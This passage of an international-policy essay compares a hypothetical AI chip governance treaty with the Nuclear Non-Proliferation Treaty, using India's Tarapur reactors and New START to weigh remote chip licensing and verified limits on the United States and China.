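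Chip importers would also gain less from one another's restraint than states without nuclear weapons do under the NPT. Brazil is safer if Argentina has no bomb, whatever the United States does, and this is a large part of why states without nuclear weapons have stayed in the treaty. If the main danger from AI comes from training runs that only a few powers can afford, Brazil gains very little when Argentina agrees to limit its data centres. The NPT's long life may therefore be weaker evidence for how an AI agreement would fare than supporters of such an agreement hope. Importers could still gain from one another's restraint if AI becomes cheap enough for a neighbour to misuse.

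The NPT has no remote off-switch either. When the United States stopped supplying Tarapur, the reactors kept running on the fuel they had. A member of parliament cited an estimate that this fuel would last until 1984, and India had time to find another supplier. If the reactors had needed an American operating licence, Washington could have stopped them in 1980, and French fuel would not have restarted them. With the three-month updates that Aarne and Petrie suggest, India would have had weeks or months to negotiate instead of years.

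India bought American reactors in the 1960s because it expected the fuel agreement to hold. An importer aware of this history would want to know before buying chips whether a later act of Congress could shut them down.

The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues could serve importers better in one respect than the NPT has served states without nuclear weapons. It would put verified limits on the United States and China from the start, giving importers something they could check, whereas the NPT provides for no inspection of the five nuclear-weapon states' progress on disarmament.

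Judging by the nuclear record, chip producers will probably accept inspection when they fear a rival producer enough to want inspectors in its fabs. Importers would then benefit from limits they had little power to demand. The United States and Russia accepted verified limits under New START, including up to 18 on-site inspections a year, because each wanted to limit the other. But in New York in 2026, the same two governments helped remove even mild requests for more transparency made by states without nuclear weapons.
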